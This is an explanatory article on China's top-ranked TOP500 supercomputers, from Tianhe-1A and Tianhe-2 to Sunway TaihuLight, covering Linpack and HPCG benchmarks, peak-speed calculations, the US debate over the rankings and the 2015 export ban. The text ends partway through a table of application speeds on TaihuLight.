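# China's Rise on the TOP500: Tianhe-1A, Tianhe-2 and Sunway TaihuLight

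## How the TOP500 ranks machines, and Tianhe-1A's first place in 2010

The TOP500 ranks the 500 fastest supercomputers among those their operators submit. It has come out every June and November since 1993. These supercomputers consist of thousands of computers, called nodes, connected by a fast network so that they can all work on one problem. American and Japanese machines held first place on every list until November 2010, when Tianhe-1A, in Tianjin, China, took it. Two more Chinese machines, Tianhe-2 and then Sunway TaihuLight, led from 2013 to 2018. China later stopped submitting its largest systems, but returned to first place in June 2026 with LineShine, a machine in Shenzhen that also leads the November 2026 list.

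Newspapers and governments have treated these ranks as a measure of national computing power. How accurate that measure is depends on what the list counts and who chooses to appear in it.

Four people compiled the list in 2010, according to TOP500's *China Grabs Supercomputing Leadership Spot in Latest Ranking* (2010): Hans Meuer of the University of Mannheim, Erich Strohmaier and Horst Simon of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, and Jack Dongarra of the University of Tennessee. They relied on results submitted by operators, as the list still does. To get a rank, an operator runs a test program on the machine and reports the result. Participation is voluntary, and most of the big cloud companies don't take part, as Reuters reported in *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026). The compilers check a random sample of entries with the sites. Under the rules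 in TOP500's call for entries (2026), they can also exclude any machine whose main purpose is a high rank.

The test program is Linpack, and the version for large machines is called HPL. It solves one very large system of n linear equations in n unknowns, where the operator chooses n and the coefficients are random and almost all nonzero. Dividing the number of arithmetic steps by the time taken gives a speed in floating-point operations per second. A petaflop/s is 10^15 of these operations per second, and an exaflop/s is 10^18. The highest speed a machine reaches is its Rmax, which determines its rank. Rpeak is the calculated speed the chips would reach if nothing delayed them. TOP500's *Frequently Asked Questions* compares it to a speed of light for the machine.

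A machine's Linpack score is close to the best it can do on any program. Many scientific programs move far more data for each calculation, so slow memory and slow networks slow them down much more. For that reason, Dongarra and others added a second benchmark, HPCG, with first results in 2014. It solves a sparse system of equations, in which each equation involves at most 27 of the unknowns, so a chip does very little arithmetic on each number before it needs the next, and scores are far lower. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) reports that in November 2026 LineShine reached 2.198 exaflop/s on Linpack and 22.00 petaflop/s on HPCG, about one hundredth as much. The TOP500 site now lists both figures but still ranks machines by Linpack alone.

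### What a Linpack run involves

The rules require a refined form of the elimination taught in school for solving two equations in two unknowns. To eliminate the first unknown, the machine subtracts a suitable multiple of the first equation from each of the others. This takes one multiplication and one subtraction for each of roughly n coefficients in each of roughly n equations, or about 2n² operations. Eliminating the second unknown takes about 2(n−1)² operations, the third about 2(n−2)², and so on, for a total of about (2/3)n³.

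For Tianhe-1A, Dongarra, Heroux and colleagues (2016), in *HPC Benchmarking*, give an n of 3,600,000. At the machine's score of 2.566 petaflop/s the sum runs:

(2/3) × (3.6 × 10^6)³ ≈ 3.11 × 10^19 operations

3.11 × 10^19 ÷ (2.566 × 10^15 per second) ≈ 12,100 seconds, or about 3.4 hours

That agrees with the listed run time. The table of coefficients holds n² numbers, about 13 trillion, so the machine performed about 2.4 million operations for each one. This high ratio leads to high scores because a chip can work for a long time on each block of numbers it fetches.

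The TOP500's compilers forbid shortcuts, such as Strassen's method, that multiply large tables of numbers in fewer steps. The score assumes (2/3)n³ operations, so an operator who used a shortcut would get credit for arithmetic that the machine never did. The compilers also forbid working at low precision and refining the answer afterwards.

### The parts of Tianhe-1A

China's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), a military university in Changsha, began the Tianhe programme in 2005. Its engineers first tried to make their own chip for the heavy arithmetic. *The TianHe-1A Supercomputer* (Yang, Liao and colleagues, 2011) describes their FT-64 processor, which they designed and tested in 2006, and a 1,024-node prototype, which they evaluated in 2007. For Tianhe-1, completed in 2009, they instead bought Intel processors and graphics processing units (GPUs) from ATI. GPUs were first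 made for drawing images, but they can do many simple calculations at once. This makes them good accelerators, which are chips that take over most of the arithmetic from the main processor.

In August 2010 NUDT rebuilt the machine as Tianhe-1A, with GPUs from the American company NVIDIA and a network it designed itself. Tianhe-1A had 7,168 compute nodes, each with two Intel processors and one GPU, plus 1,024 service nodes.

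| Part | Number | Designer | Contribution to peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xeon X5670 processors | 14,336 | Intel (US) | 1.01 petaflop/s |
| Tesla M2050 GPUs | 7,168 | NVIDIA (US) | 3.69 petaflop/s |
| FT-1000 processors, in service nodes | 2,048 | NUDT (China) | none |
| Network chips | not given | NUDT (China) | none |

Tianhe-1A's peak speed is the sum of the peak speeds of its processors. Each node had two Xeon X5670s and a GPU. Each Xeon had six cores running at 2.93 billion cycles a second, and each core could finish four operations per cycle, so the two Xeons could reach 140.64 gigaflop/s (billions of operations per second). The GPU could reach 515 gigaflop/s, bringing the total to 655.64 gigaflop/s per node and 4.70 petaflop/s across all 7,168 nodes.

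The GPUs supplied 79 per cent of Tianhe-1A's theoretical peak. Without them, the peak would have been 1.01 petaflop/s, less than the actual score of the fifth machine on the same list, Hopper in California. The Chinese processors, eight-core chips running at 1 gigahertz, worked at the front end, where users log in and submit jobs. They added nothing to the peak, which came entirely from the computing nodes. All the arithmetic behind the first Chinese No. 1 ran on American-designed chips, a dependence that mattered in 2015, when the US government restricted exports of such chips to NUDT.

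NUDT designed both chips in the network, one to connect each node and one to route traffic between them. It arranged the switches as a "fat tree", in which links have more capacity towards the trunk so that distant nodes can exchange data without congestion. Each connection carried 160 gigabits per second, counting both directions. Dongarra told SIAM News, in *Chinese Supercomputer Emerges at Head of Latest Top500 List* (2010), that this was twice as fast as QDR InfiniBand, the network that many supercomputer builders then bought off the shelf. He also said the interconnect was what truly set the machine apart. Nebulae, another Chinese system on the same list, also combined Intel processors with NVIDIA GPUs but used ordinary InfiniBand. It came third with 1.27 petaflop/s, so a machine could evidently rank high with bought parts alone.

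### Why it reached only 55 per cent of its peak

Tianhe-1A's 2.566 petaflop/s was 55 per cent of its theoretical peak, a shortfall typical of its hybrid design, which mixed processors with accelerators. Dongarra and colleagues say that hybrid machines reach only half to two thirds of their peak on Linpack. By their figures, Japan's K computer, which used a single kind of processor, reached more than 90 per cent.

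The difficulty was keeping the GPUs supplied with data. At 8 bytes per number, the coefficients for n = 3,600,000 fill about 104 terabytes, or 14.5 gigabytes for each computing node, but each GPU had 3 gigabytes of memory. Most of a node's share therefore had to stay in main memory, and the node had to move blocks of it to the GPU and back throughout the run. A GPU does no arithmetic while it waits for its next block. The node also had to divide the work between two kinds of chip with very different speeds, and whichever finished first was idle until the other finished.

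NUDT's engineers worked on both problems. Yang and colleagues describe a method that adapts the division of work between processor and GPU, and a "software pipeline" that sends data to the GPU while it is still calculating. Some of this must have helped, since Tianhe-1 had reached only 47 per cent of its peak in 2009. But Tianhe-1A also had new GPUs and a faster network, so it is hard to say which change helped most.

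The choice of n may also have lowered the measured speed. The TOP500's compilers advise operators to fill about 80 per cent of memory, and a larger n means more arithmetic for each number moved. NUDT's run filled less than half of the memory in the computing nodes. Filling 80 per cent would have required an n of about 4.8 million and, at the same speed, taken roughly eight hours.

### Jaguar, and one list in first place

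Tianhe-1A displaced Jaguar, a Cray system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee that had led the two previous lists with 1.76 petaflop/s. Tianhe-1A was 46 per cent faster and drew much less power, 4.04 megawatts against about 6.9. It performed 635 million operations per second per watt, compared with about 255 million for Jaguar, which had no GPUs. NUDT deserves some credit for this efficiency, but a good deal of it belongs to NVIDIA. IBM's BlueGene/Q, an American prototype on the same list, was more efficient still, at 1,680 million.

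Dongarra had told the *New York Times* shortly before the list came out that a faster system was unlikely to appear soon. But Tianhe-1A held first place for only one list before Japan's K computer replaced it in June 2011. K's best score, 10.51 petaflop/s, was four times Tianhe-1A's.

### The American argument over what it meant

Obama referred to Tianhe-1A, without naming it, in his State of the Union speech on 25 January 2011. In a passage about Chinese and Indian investment in education and research, *Address Before a Joint Session of the Congress* (2011) says that China had recently become home to "the world's fastest computer", but does not mention who made its chips. A few minutes later Obama said "This is our generation's Sputnik moment", referring to the Soviet satellite of 1957 that had shocked the United States into spending on science. He meant research in general, and promised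 money for biomedicine, information technology and clean energy. He also praised the nuclear power work being done on supercomputers at Oak Ridge. Scientific American's *Obama's State of the Union* identified the machine doing that work as Jaguar, which was then second on the TOP500.

Tianhe-1A was "the world's fastest computer" as measured by the Linpack benchmark. The TOP500's compilers have long complained, including on the list's *About* page, that politicians tend to take a rank as valid for all applications, "which of course is not true".

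Obama's own science advisers had gone further less than six weeks earlier. On 16 December 2010 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology released *Designing a Digital Future*, a review of federal research in computing, which recommended that the United States stop competing for the top of rankings based on floating-point speed. The review's co-chairs, council member David Shaw and Ed Lazowska of the University of Washington, presented the report. *PCAST Finds IT R&D Critical to U.S. Competitiveness*, from the Computing Research Association (CRA), quotes them as calling the contest "an arms race we don't really find beneficial". They argued that first place was exceptionally expensive and did not guarantee a useful machine. Shaw particularly worried that buying big computers would use up the money for research, which might let the country leap past the existing technology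 altogether.

The technical case came from William Gropp, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois who had helped to draft the report. In *High-performance computing in the PCAST Report*, Gropp (2011) wrote that Linpack stresses the rate of arithmetic and does not test things that often matter more to scientists, such as how fast data can move inside the machine. He wanted the government to pay for "sustained performance" on a wide range of problems. He had a stake in the answer, because he was also a principal investigator on Blue Waters, a supercomputer project with that aim. His argument is still right, and Tianhe-1A is a fair illustration of it. Adding 7,168 GPUs to a machine of modest peak speed could put it at the top of the list, whether or not the GPUs made a weather model run faster.

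The president and the council disagreed less than the terms "Sputnik" and "arms race" suggest. Both wanted more money for research, but they disagreed about whether a foreign machine at the top of the list was a good reason to spend it. The president's argument was weaker, because he cited the rank as evidence of a lead without saying what the rank measured. The council's position also has a weakness. A Linpack score is a narrow measure, but it is hard to run the test for three and a half hours across 7,168 nodes without real competence. The TOP500's compilers say they have seen many new systems too unstable to finish it. NUDT's machine, which had a new network, completed the test within months of being rebuilt.

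Dongarra told SIAM News that "this isn't a race" and that Tianhe-1A was a sign that China was serious about using supercomputers for science, engineering and economic growth. Dongarra knew the system well, reported that the Chinese had supplied every detail requested, and also held a post at Oak Ridge, home of the machine that had just lost first place. Other parts of the interview do seem to describe a race. Dongarra warned that China's rise "should not go unnoticed" if the United States wanted to remain competitive, and spoke of a "leapfrog effect" in which one country after another builds a large system and takes the lead.

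Dongarra compared Tianhe-1A with the Earth Simulator, the Japanese machine that had startled Americans in 2002. By Dongarra and colleagues' scores, the Earth Simulator was almost five times as fast as the previous leader, at 35.9 teraflop/s (trillions of operations per second) against 7.23, although in the interview Dongarra put the margin at 3.4 times. It kept first place for five lists. Yet Dongarra described it as a single huge investment with no programme behind it, and said that it had no internet connection and that users had to travel to Yokohama. Tianhe-1A had a much smaller lead and lost it much sooner, but it was to be one of a series. On this view, an observer learns little from the margin on any one list and more from whether the country builds another machine.

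Losing first place to the Earth Simulator had also prompted a response in Washington. In *Current State of HPC in the United States*, a talk given a month before Tianhe-1A took the lead, Simon (2010) recalled that the National Research Council had responded with a report in 2004. He credited that report and a federal task force with the state of American supercomputing in 2010.

In a talk in San Francisco on 23 February 2011, Dona Crawford, who ran computing at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, addressed whether China had surpassed the United States in supercomputing. *Dona Crawford addresses China's rise as supercomputing power* (Johnston, 2011) reproduces the talk. Crawford said that China had done so by the TOP500's measure, but not in the "computing ecosystem", which meant everything that makes the hardware usable, from mathematical models and algorithms to compilers, storage and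 debugging tools. The United States had worked on that ecosystem for six decades, and China for one.

Some of the evidence for the second answer was strong. American companies had built 90 per cent of the systems on the list, and China, with 42 systems, was a distant second to the United States with 275. The evidence that the United States was the "undisputed world leader" on the day of the talk was weaker. Crawford cited two reports, from 2004 and 2006, both written years before NUDT built Tianhe-1A. Crawford also had a budget to defend, and complained in the talk that the United States had no funded plan for reaching an exaflop/s, at a time when Congress was looking for cuts.

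Still, Crawford paid more attention than the others to China's plans, and called the list a "wake-up call" because of them. According to a talk by Xue-bin Chi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, China had budgeted $2 billion for its next five-year plan, which was to produce several machines in the petaflop/s range and at least one of 100 petaflop/s, about forty times Tianhe-1A's score. Under the plan after that, China aimed for between 1 and 10 exaflop/s by 2020. It also meant to build its future machines entirely from its own technology, including the processors.

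## Tianhe-2, 2013 to 2015, and the American export ban

About a year after Crawford's talk, an American working group of intelligence analysts, defence officials and computing specialists made its own estimate of where foreign supercomputing was heading. The group did two months of research and met for three days in April 2012. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) released the assessment, with redactions, in November 2023 under the Freedom of Information Act.

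The group still ranked the United States first, based on the number and variety of its programs, its installed machines and its trained workforce. It described China as aspiring to lead. It thought the United States knew enough to build an exaflop/s machine by 2018, but that a usable one would need significant investment at a time when government spending was falling. The group also warned that other countries might deny the United States the best components if it lost its lead. Within three years, the US government was denying such components to China.

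In 2016 the National Security Agency and the Department of Energy invited about 60 specialists to a meeting to update the 2012 assessment. According to the meeting's report, *U.S. Leadership in High Performance Computing (HPC)* (2016), the 2012 group had noted how fast Chinese investment was growing and thought it quite possible that China would overtake the United States.

Chips were the obvious weak point. The 2012 group quoted Hu Weiwu, chief designer of China's Godson processors, who had said in 2011 that Chinese-made chips would take another decade to meet the home market's needs. But *China*, a survey from the Institute for Defense Analyses in Virginia by Alspector, Brenner and colleagues, described three families of processor that China was already working on, ShenWei, Godson and FeiTeng. The front-end chips in Tianhe-1A were FeiTeng, and the Sunway BlueLight supercomputer already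 reached nearly a petaflop/s on ShenWei chips. The survey dates from shortly after the November 2012 list, on which China's best system had slipped to eighth place.

### The machine NUDT unveiled in June 2013

NUDT took first place on the June 2013 list with Tianhe-2, two years earlier than expected. TOP500 (2013) announced a score of 33.86 petaflop/s, almost twice the 17.59 of the previous leader, Titan at Oak Ridge, and 13 times the score of Tianhe-1A, which was by then tenth. Tianhe-2 led six lists in a row, through November 2015.

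Tianhe-2 had 16,000 nodes, each with two Intel Xeon processors and three Xeon Phis. The Xeon Phi, Intel's rival to the GPU, was an accelerator made of many small cores. The developers' own paper, *MilkyWay-2 supercomputer* (Liao, Xiao and colleagues, 2014), stresses that the two kinds of chip had similar instruction sets, whereas a GPU and the processor beside it have quite different ones.

Tianhe-2's peak follows from the same sum as Tianhe-1A's, cores times billions of cycles a second times operations per cycle:

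Two Xeons: 2 × 12 × 2.2 × 8 = 422.4 gigaflop/s

Three Xeon Phis: 3 × 57 × 1.1 × 16 = 3,009.6 gigaflop/s

One node: 3,432 gigaflop/s

16,000 nodes: 54.9 petaflop/s

The Xeon Phis therefore supplied about 88 per cent of the peak, and the Xeons supplied the rest. Their combined peak matches the figure listed in TOP500 (2013), so that figure includes nothing from Chinese chips. Tianhe-2 reached 62 per cent of its peak on Linpack, compared with 55 per cent for Tianhe-1A.

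Other parts of Tianhe-2 were Chinese. NUDT designed the chips for the network, TH Express-2, and the 4,096 front-end processors, called FT-1500. It also developed the operating system, a version of Linux called Kylin. TOP500's *Highlights* (2013) gives each FT-1500 a speed of 144 gigaflop/s, about two thirds that of the Xeon. The FT-1000 in Tianhe-1A ran at 8 gigaflop/s, according to Alspector and colleagues, so NUDT's processors had become 18 times as fast in three years.

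Dongarra, who had toured the development site in May 2013, said that most of the system's features were Chinese and that its builders were "only using Intel for the main compute part". This is a fair account of who did the engineering, but Linpack measures the main compute part, and there Tianhe-2 depended on American chips as completely as Tianhe-1A had, using 80,000 of them. *Uncle Sam Shocks Intel With a Ban on Xeon Supercomputers in China*, an article on the TOP500 site, claims that Intel sold them at a discount of nearly 70 per cent, though Intel staff disputed the writer's information.

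### Power, memory and the complaint about software

Tianhe-2 drew 17.8 megawatts during its Linpack run, and about 24 with cooling. It performed 1,902 million operations per second per watt, three times as many as Tianhe-1A but fewer than Titan's 2,143 million.

Tianhe-2 did well on HPCG, the benchmark that exposes slow memory and networks. In the June 2014 results (HPCG, 2014), it came first with 0.58 petaflop/s, ahead of Japan's K computer with 0.427 and Titan with 0.322. The results covered only 15 machines and did not include Sequoia, third on the TOP500. Still, Tianhe-2's first place did not depend wholly on the choice of Linpack, although its lead was smaller on HPCG, where it was 1.4 times as fast as K, compared with 3.2 times on Linpack.

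Neither benchmark shows whether scientists can use a machine, and in June 2014 some Chinese researchers complained that they could not use Tianhe-2. Chi Xuebin, a computing official at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, compared it to a giant without the software "to support its thinking soul", and said that some users would need years, or even a decade, to write the code they needed. The South China Morning Post's *China's world-beating supercomputer fails to impress some potential clients* adds that the machine had cost 2.5 billion yuan, that its electricity cost 400,000 to 600,000 yuan a day, and that it had served 120 clients at 34 per cent of its capacity. Yuan Xuefeng, director of the Guangzhou centre that housed it, accepted that it had shortcomings, but said that its calculations could save years of experiments and that the centre would train young programmers.

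Lu Yutong, Tianhe-2's deputy chief designer at NUDT, responded to criticism of the machine, as Trader (2014) reports in *China's Supercomputing Strategy Called Out*. She pointed out that Linpack measures actual performance, and said that Tianhe-2 consumed about as much energy as Titan and Sequoia and far less than K. Her energy comparison holds per operation, but in total Tianhe-2 drew more than twice as much power as Titan, and more than K.

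Lu also listed fields in which scientists were using the machine. He mentioned that SeisSol, an earthquake simulation run on Tianhe-2, was a finalist for the Gordon Bell Prize, a yearly award for the best scientific application on a supercomputer. This is good evidence that skilled programmers could get results from Tianhe-2, but we can learn little from it about Chinese software, because SeisSol came from universities in Munich. Lu agreed with the critics that China was still behind on software.

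The 34 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the machine had begun trial operations only that April. In the South China Morning Post's *Chinese supercomputer 'too slow' to compete in race for hypersonic weapons*, some Chinese computer scientists call machines like Tianhe-2 "face projects", built to win a place on the list. The American specialists who met in 2016 similarly wrote that China's earlier systems had been "unimpressive except for running benchmarks". Both judgements seem too harsh, because few programs anywhere ran on the scale of a supersonic combustion simulation that Lu described in 2015. It used 998,400 of Tianhe-2's cores, about a third of the machine, at 79 per cent parallel efficiency.

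### The Entity List rule of February 2015

On 18 February 2015, the US Commerce Department added NUDT and the national supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin to its Entity List of foreign bodies to which American goods may be exported only under licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015) explains that NUDT had used American processors and boards to build Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2, and that the government believed these machines had a role in "nuclear explosive activities".

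A committee of officials from the departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and sometimes the Treasury, decides by majority vote who goes on the list. It needs "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that an organization has acted or may act against American security or foreign policy. In this case it published no evidence that anyone had used the machines for nuclear work.

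Under the rule, exporters needed a licence to supply the Chinese centres with any item covered by American export regulations, with no exceptions. Applications would be reviewed case by case, so on paper the centres could still buy American chips. The committee, by contrast, set a presumption of denial for seven people and companies in Pakistan and the United Arab Emirates that were listed in the same rule for allegedly supporting an armed group.

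According to Intel's statement in The Register's *US govt bans Intel from selling chips to China's supercomputer boffins* (2015), the Commerce Department had already told the company in August 2014 that it needed a licence to ship Xeons and Xeon Phis for certain supercomputer projects of Inspur, a Chinese server company. Intel applied, and the department turned it down. Lu said that NUDT learned of the restriction around the end of September 2014, when Intel's engineers stopped helping with the machine. The restriction became public only in April 2015.

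The stated ground for the ban was plausible. The United States used supercomputers to maintain its own nuclear weapons without test explosions, as the 2012 group had noted, and NUDT is a military university. Lu rejected the allegation in a Scientific Computing World interview, *An open invitation to work on the worlds fastest computer*. She said that the centre was open and did basic research, and cited a May 2014 agreement that gave Britain's Hartree Centre access to Tianhe-2. But British access did not rule out military use, and the combustion simulation that Lu presented in July 2015 modelled a scramjet, an engine that can power a hypersonic missile as well as a research aircraft.

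Trader relays a Chinese news report from July 2014 that the Tianhe-1 in Changsha had stood unused since 2013 in a leaky, mouldy computer room while a university and the provincial government argued over it. If so, at least one of the listed centres had a machine that was not running any simulations. The report is third-hand, and the US government may have had better information. Without seeing the evidence, an outsider cannot tell whether US officials had found weapons work or had inferred it from what such machines can do.

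The US government had let NUDT buy American chips for years before the ban. James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, offered an informed guess about the timing in Popular Science's *The Global Race To Build The Fastest Supercomputer*. He thought that China had become better at computing for military intelligence in the previous year or two, and that this probably worried the US government.

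### From Xeon Phi to Matrix-2000

NUDT had planned to raise Tianhe-2's peak to about 100 petaflop/s in 2015. According to Lu, Intel had already delivered enough Xeons for the larger machine, which was to have about 18,000 nodes, and NUDT had upgraded the network. Only the new Xeon Phis were missing. The ban blocked their delivery and ended Intel's help with the old Xeon Phis, which had been unstable.

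NUDT turned to its own digital signal processor, a chip designed for repetitive arithmetic on streams of data, and adapted it into an accelerator called Matrix-2000. Its engineers also had to write an operating system, a compiler, a driver and libraries for the accelerator, all of which Intel had supplied for the Xeon Phi. In July 2015 Lu expected a delay of about a year.

It took longer. In September 2017, when NUDT presented the details, the upgrade was about a quarter complete. Each Matrix-2000 had 128 cores running at 1.2 billion cycles a second, and each core could finish 16 operations per cycle:

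128 × 1.2 × 16 = 2,457.6 gigaflop/s, or about 2.46 teraflop/s

That was nearly two and a half times the speed of the old Xeon Phi, so two per node could replace three. *Tianhe-2 Supercomputer Being Upgraded to 95 Petaflops* (Feldman, 2017) lists 17,792 nodes, each with two of the new accelerators and the two original Xeons. By the same calculation as before, the accelerators supplied 92 per cent of the new peak, so the American share of the machine's peak speed had fallen from 100 per cent to 8 per cent. NUDT said that a Chinese factory had made the chip, but would not disclose the manufacturing process.

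The finished machine, Tianhe-2A, ranked fourth on the June 2018 list with 61.4 petaflop/s, according to TOP500 (2018). It used less than 4 per cent more power than Tianhe-2.

### Delay, push, or both

The ban clearly delayed the Tianhe line. An upgrade planned for 2015 did not reach the list until 2018, and for those three years users in Guangzhou had about half the computing power that NUDT had intended. The ban probably caused most of the delay but not all of it, since NUDT might have run late with Intel's chips too.

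The delay held Tianhe-2 to about half its intended speed for three years but did not change its rank. If NUDT had finished on time and reached the same 62 per cent of a 100-petaflop/s peak, Tianhe-2 would have scored about 62 petaflop/s in 2015 and kept first place, as it did anyway. It would still have lost first place to Sunway TaihuLight, at 93 petaflop/s, in June 2016, and it would still have ranked fourth in June 2018, behind Summit, TaihuLight and Sierra.

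There is also a good case that the ban pushed China to build its own chips, though people often overstate it. The Register predicted in April 2015 that the embargo would "add impetus" to China's processor industry, and said the committee was foolish or misinformed if it expected to dent China's plans. The Matrix-2000 partly supports this. HPCwire (2017) quotes Dongarra as saying that NUDT had taken about two years to replace the Xeon Phi with a chip roughly as fast as Intel's then-current model, which he called "an impressive result". Lu said in 2015 that the next system would also have a Chinese main processor.

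But NUDT had tested its own FT-64 processor in 2006, and China had three processor families under way before Tianhe-2. The official plan that Crawford described in 2011 already called for machines built entirely from Chinese technology. The ban changed NUDT's choice for one machine. In 2013, NUDT still preferred to buy Intel's accelerators even though it was developing its own chips, and it would very likely have done so again in 2015. After the ban, it had to finish a Chinese accelerator instead. So the ban did both things, but its effect on the Tianhe line is much easier to establish than its effect on Chinese chipmaking as a whole.

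Michael Hayden, a former head of the NSA, had argued in the *Washington Post* that earlier limits on chip exports were undermining the American computer industry, and that the industry's health mattered more than an advantage over any one country. The specialists who met in 2016 wanted export controls updated to reflect "the new reality of Chinese technological capability".

### The National Strategic Computing Initiative

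On 29 July 2015, five months after the Entity List rule, Obama signed Executive Order 13702, which created the National Strategic Computing Initiative. According to GAO's *High-Performance Computing* (2021), a review by Congress's audit office, the order made it American policy to "sustain and enhance" the country's scientific, technological and economic leadership in supercomputing. The order drew some of its content from the 2012 assessment.

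The order gave ten agencies five objectives:

- to speed up delivery of a "capable" exascale system, meaning one that could perform at least an exaflop/s
- to bring together the technology for simulation and for data analysis
- to find, within 15 years, a way forward after current semiconductor technology reaches its limits
- to strengthen the national base of software, networks and skilled people
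- to share the benefits of research between government, industry and universities

Only one of these is about building a very fast machine, and even there the agencies wanted more than speed. Their 2016 plan defined a capable system as one with affordable power consumption, adequate memory and networking, reliability, and programs that people could write without extraordinary effort. Gropp and the president's science advisers had wanted something close to this in 2010. The press nonetheless reported a race. Popular Science described the goal as a machine 30 times as powerful as Tianhe-2 by 2025, and Tim Stevens of King's College London told the magazine that there was "no real conceivable reason" for the United States to beat China to it.

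The plan aimed for capable exascale computing by the mid-2020s, several years after 2018, the date the 2012 group had thought possible. Funding was part of the difficulty. GAO found that the agencies generally received no money to carry out the plan and fitted the work into existing programmes. The large exception was the Department of Energy, which committed $2.2 billion to exascale computing between fiscal years 2016 and 2020, including money for three machines.

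## Sunway TaihuLight, 2016 to 2018, and its Chinese processor

Less than eleven months after Obama signed the order, another Chinese machine took first place, this time without American processors. Sunway TaihuLight, at the National Supercomputing Center in Wuxi, west of Shanghai, entered the list on 20 June 2016 with 93.0 petaflop/s, 2.75 times Tianhe-2's score. Dongarra (2016) noted in *Sunway TaihuLight supercomputer makes its appearance* that the next six machines combined were barely faster.

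The National Research Center of Parallel Computer Engineering and Technology (NRCPC), not NUDT, built TaihuLight, using the SW26010 processor from the Shanghai High Performance IC Design Center. The project cost about 1.8 billion yuan, including the building and software.

### A chip with 260 cores

Each of TaihuLight's 40,960 nodes has one SW26010 and no separate accelerator. *The Sunway TaihuLight supercomputer* (Fu, Liao and colleagues, 2016) describes the chip as four identical groups of cores. Each group has one managing core, 64 computing cores in an eight-by-eight grid, and its own 8 gigabytes of main memory. The managing core is a complete processor core that can run an operating system and reorder instructions to save time. The computing cores lack most of these abilities because the designers wanted as much arithmetic as possible from simple circuits.

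The SW26010's largest simplification is that its computing cores have no data cache, the small, fast memory in which the hardware of most processors automatically keeps copies of recently used data. Each core instead has 64 kilobytes of local memory, enough for about 8,000 numbers, and the programmer must decide what goes into it. The program copies a block of data from main memory into local memory and later copies the results back, as *Massively Scaling Seismic Processing on Sunway TaihuLight Supercomputer* (2019) explains. Cores in the same row or column can also pass numbers directly to each other without going through main memory. Software can make the local memory imitate a cache, but Fu and colleagues found this slow.

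The chip runs at 1.45 billion cycles a second. Rupp (2016) gives 8 operations per cycle for a computing core and twice that for a managing core, so the peak speed is:

256 computing cores: 256 × 1.45 × 8 = 2,969.6 gigaflop/s

4 managing cores: 4 × 1.45 × 16 = 92.8 gigaflop/s

One chip: 3,062.4 gigaflop/s, or 3.06 teraflop/s

40,960 chips: 125.4 petaflop/s

This figure matches the peak performance listed in TOP500 (2016), so none of TaihuLight's peak came from American chips, which had supplied the entire peak of Tianhe-1A and the original Tianhe-2.

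On Linpack, TaihuLight reached 74 per cent of its peak, compared with 62 per cent for Tianhe-2. One likely reason is that its computing cores share a chip and main memory with the managing cores, so a node does not have to send data to a separate accelerator and back. The operators also chose a very large problem. According to Innovative Computing Laboratory (2016), n was 12,288,000, which fills roughly nine tenths of the machine's memory, and the run took 3.7 hours. Japan's K computer took 29.5 hours for a slightly smaller problem.

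TaihuLight drew 15.4 megawatts during the run, less than Tianhe-2's 17.8. It performed about 6,050 million operations per second per watt, roughly three times as many as Tianhe-2 or Titan. Part of this efficiency came from its limited memory. Feldman (2016) pointed out in *China Tops Supercomputer Rankings with New 93-Petaflop Machine* that TaihuLight had 1.3 petabytes, less than the much slower K computer, and that a more reasonable amount would have increased its power consumption significantly.

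It is less certain that the network was Chinese. Feldman describes it as homegrown, and the Wuxi centre told Dongarra the same. But Dongarra said in The Next Platform's *A Look Inside China’s Chart-Topping New Supercomputer* that it looked like InfiniBand and might come from Mellanox, an Israeli company. *PEPS++* (2018), a paper on a physics program for TaihuLight, calls it an InfiniBand network. Foreign network parts would not change the calculated peak speed, but they would weaken the claim that China built the entire machine from its own technology.

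### Twenty-two operations for every byte

TaihuLight's main weakness is the connection between each chip and its main memory, which carries 136.5 gigabytes a second. Dividing the chip's peak speed by this figure gives:

3,062.4 ÷ 136.5 ≈ 22.4 operations per byte

A number takes up 8 bytes, so a program must do about 180 operations on each number it fetches to keep the chip fully busy. Linpack can do this, but many scientific programs cannot. Dongarra's September 2016 slides, *International HPC Activities*, give about 7 operations per byte for Knights Landing, then Intel's newest Xeon Phi.

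Rupp thought this comparison a little unfair to the SW26010. Intel's Knights Landing gets its low figure from 16 gigabytes of especially fast memory. When a problem needs more memory than that, the chip has to use slower memory, and its figure rises to about 26 operations per byte, higher than the SW26010's. Rupp still expected TaihuLight to do worse than Tianhe-2 on programs limited by memory bandwidth, because TaihuLight had only half as much in total.

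The HPCG results supported this. In HPCG (2016), the June 2016 ranking, TaihuLight came third with 0.37 petaflop/s, or 0.3 per cent of its peak, behind Tianhe-2 with 0.58 and K with 0.55. By June 2017 it had improved to 0.48 but slipped to fourth. The TOP500 site's HPCG list for that month puts K first with 0.60, followed by Tianhe-2 and Switzerland's Piz Daint. TaihuLight was almost nine times as fast as K on Linpack but 20 per cent slower on HPCG, although K had first led the TOP500 in 2011.

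TaihuLight's HPCG score rose by 30 per cent in that year, though its listed hardware did not change. The gain probably came from better programming, so the first score understated what the machine could do. Even the second score was only 0.4 per cent of the machine's peak performance.

### What scientists ran on it

According to Dongarra's slides, a program written for an ordinary computer typically runs on TaihuLight without changes, but only on the managing cores. Those cores supply just 3 per cent of the machine's peak performance. To use the other cores, programmers have to rewrite their code. For one atmospheric model, ten people expanded 20,000 lines of code to 100,000. The Wuxi centre had 20 staff to help users with this. By September 2016 the machine had 35 applications, six of them running at full scale.

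Three of the six finalists for the 2016 Gordon Bell Prize used TaihuLight. The table compares their speeds, and that of the 2017 winner, with the two benchmark results. The atmospheric solver's speed is the final figure from ACM (2016), the awarding body's announcement. The speeds of the other two 2016 finalists come from NSA-DOE.

| Program on TaihuLight | Speed (petaflop/s) | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|
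| Linpack | 93.0 | 74% |
| Separation of a mixture into regions (2016 finalist) | 39.7 | 32% |
| Ocean surface waves (2016 finalist) | 30.7 | 25% |
| Tangshan earthquake (2017 winner) | 18.9 | 15% |
| Atmospheric solver (2016 winner) | 7.95 | 6% |
| HPCG, June 2017 | 0.48 | 0.4% |

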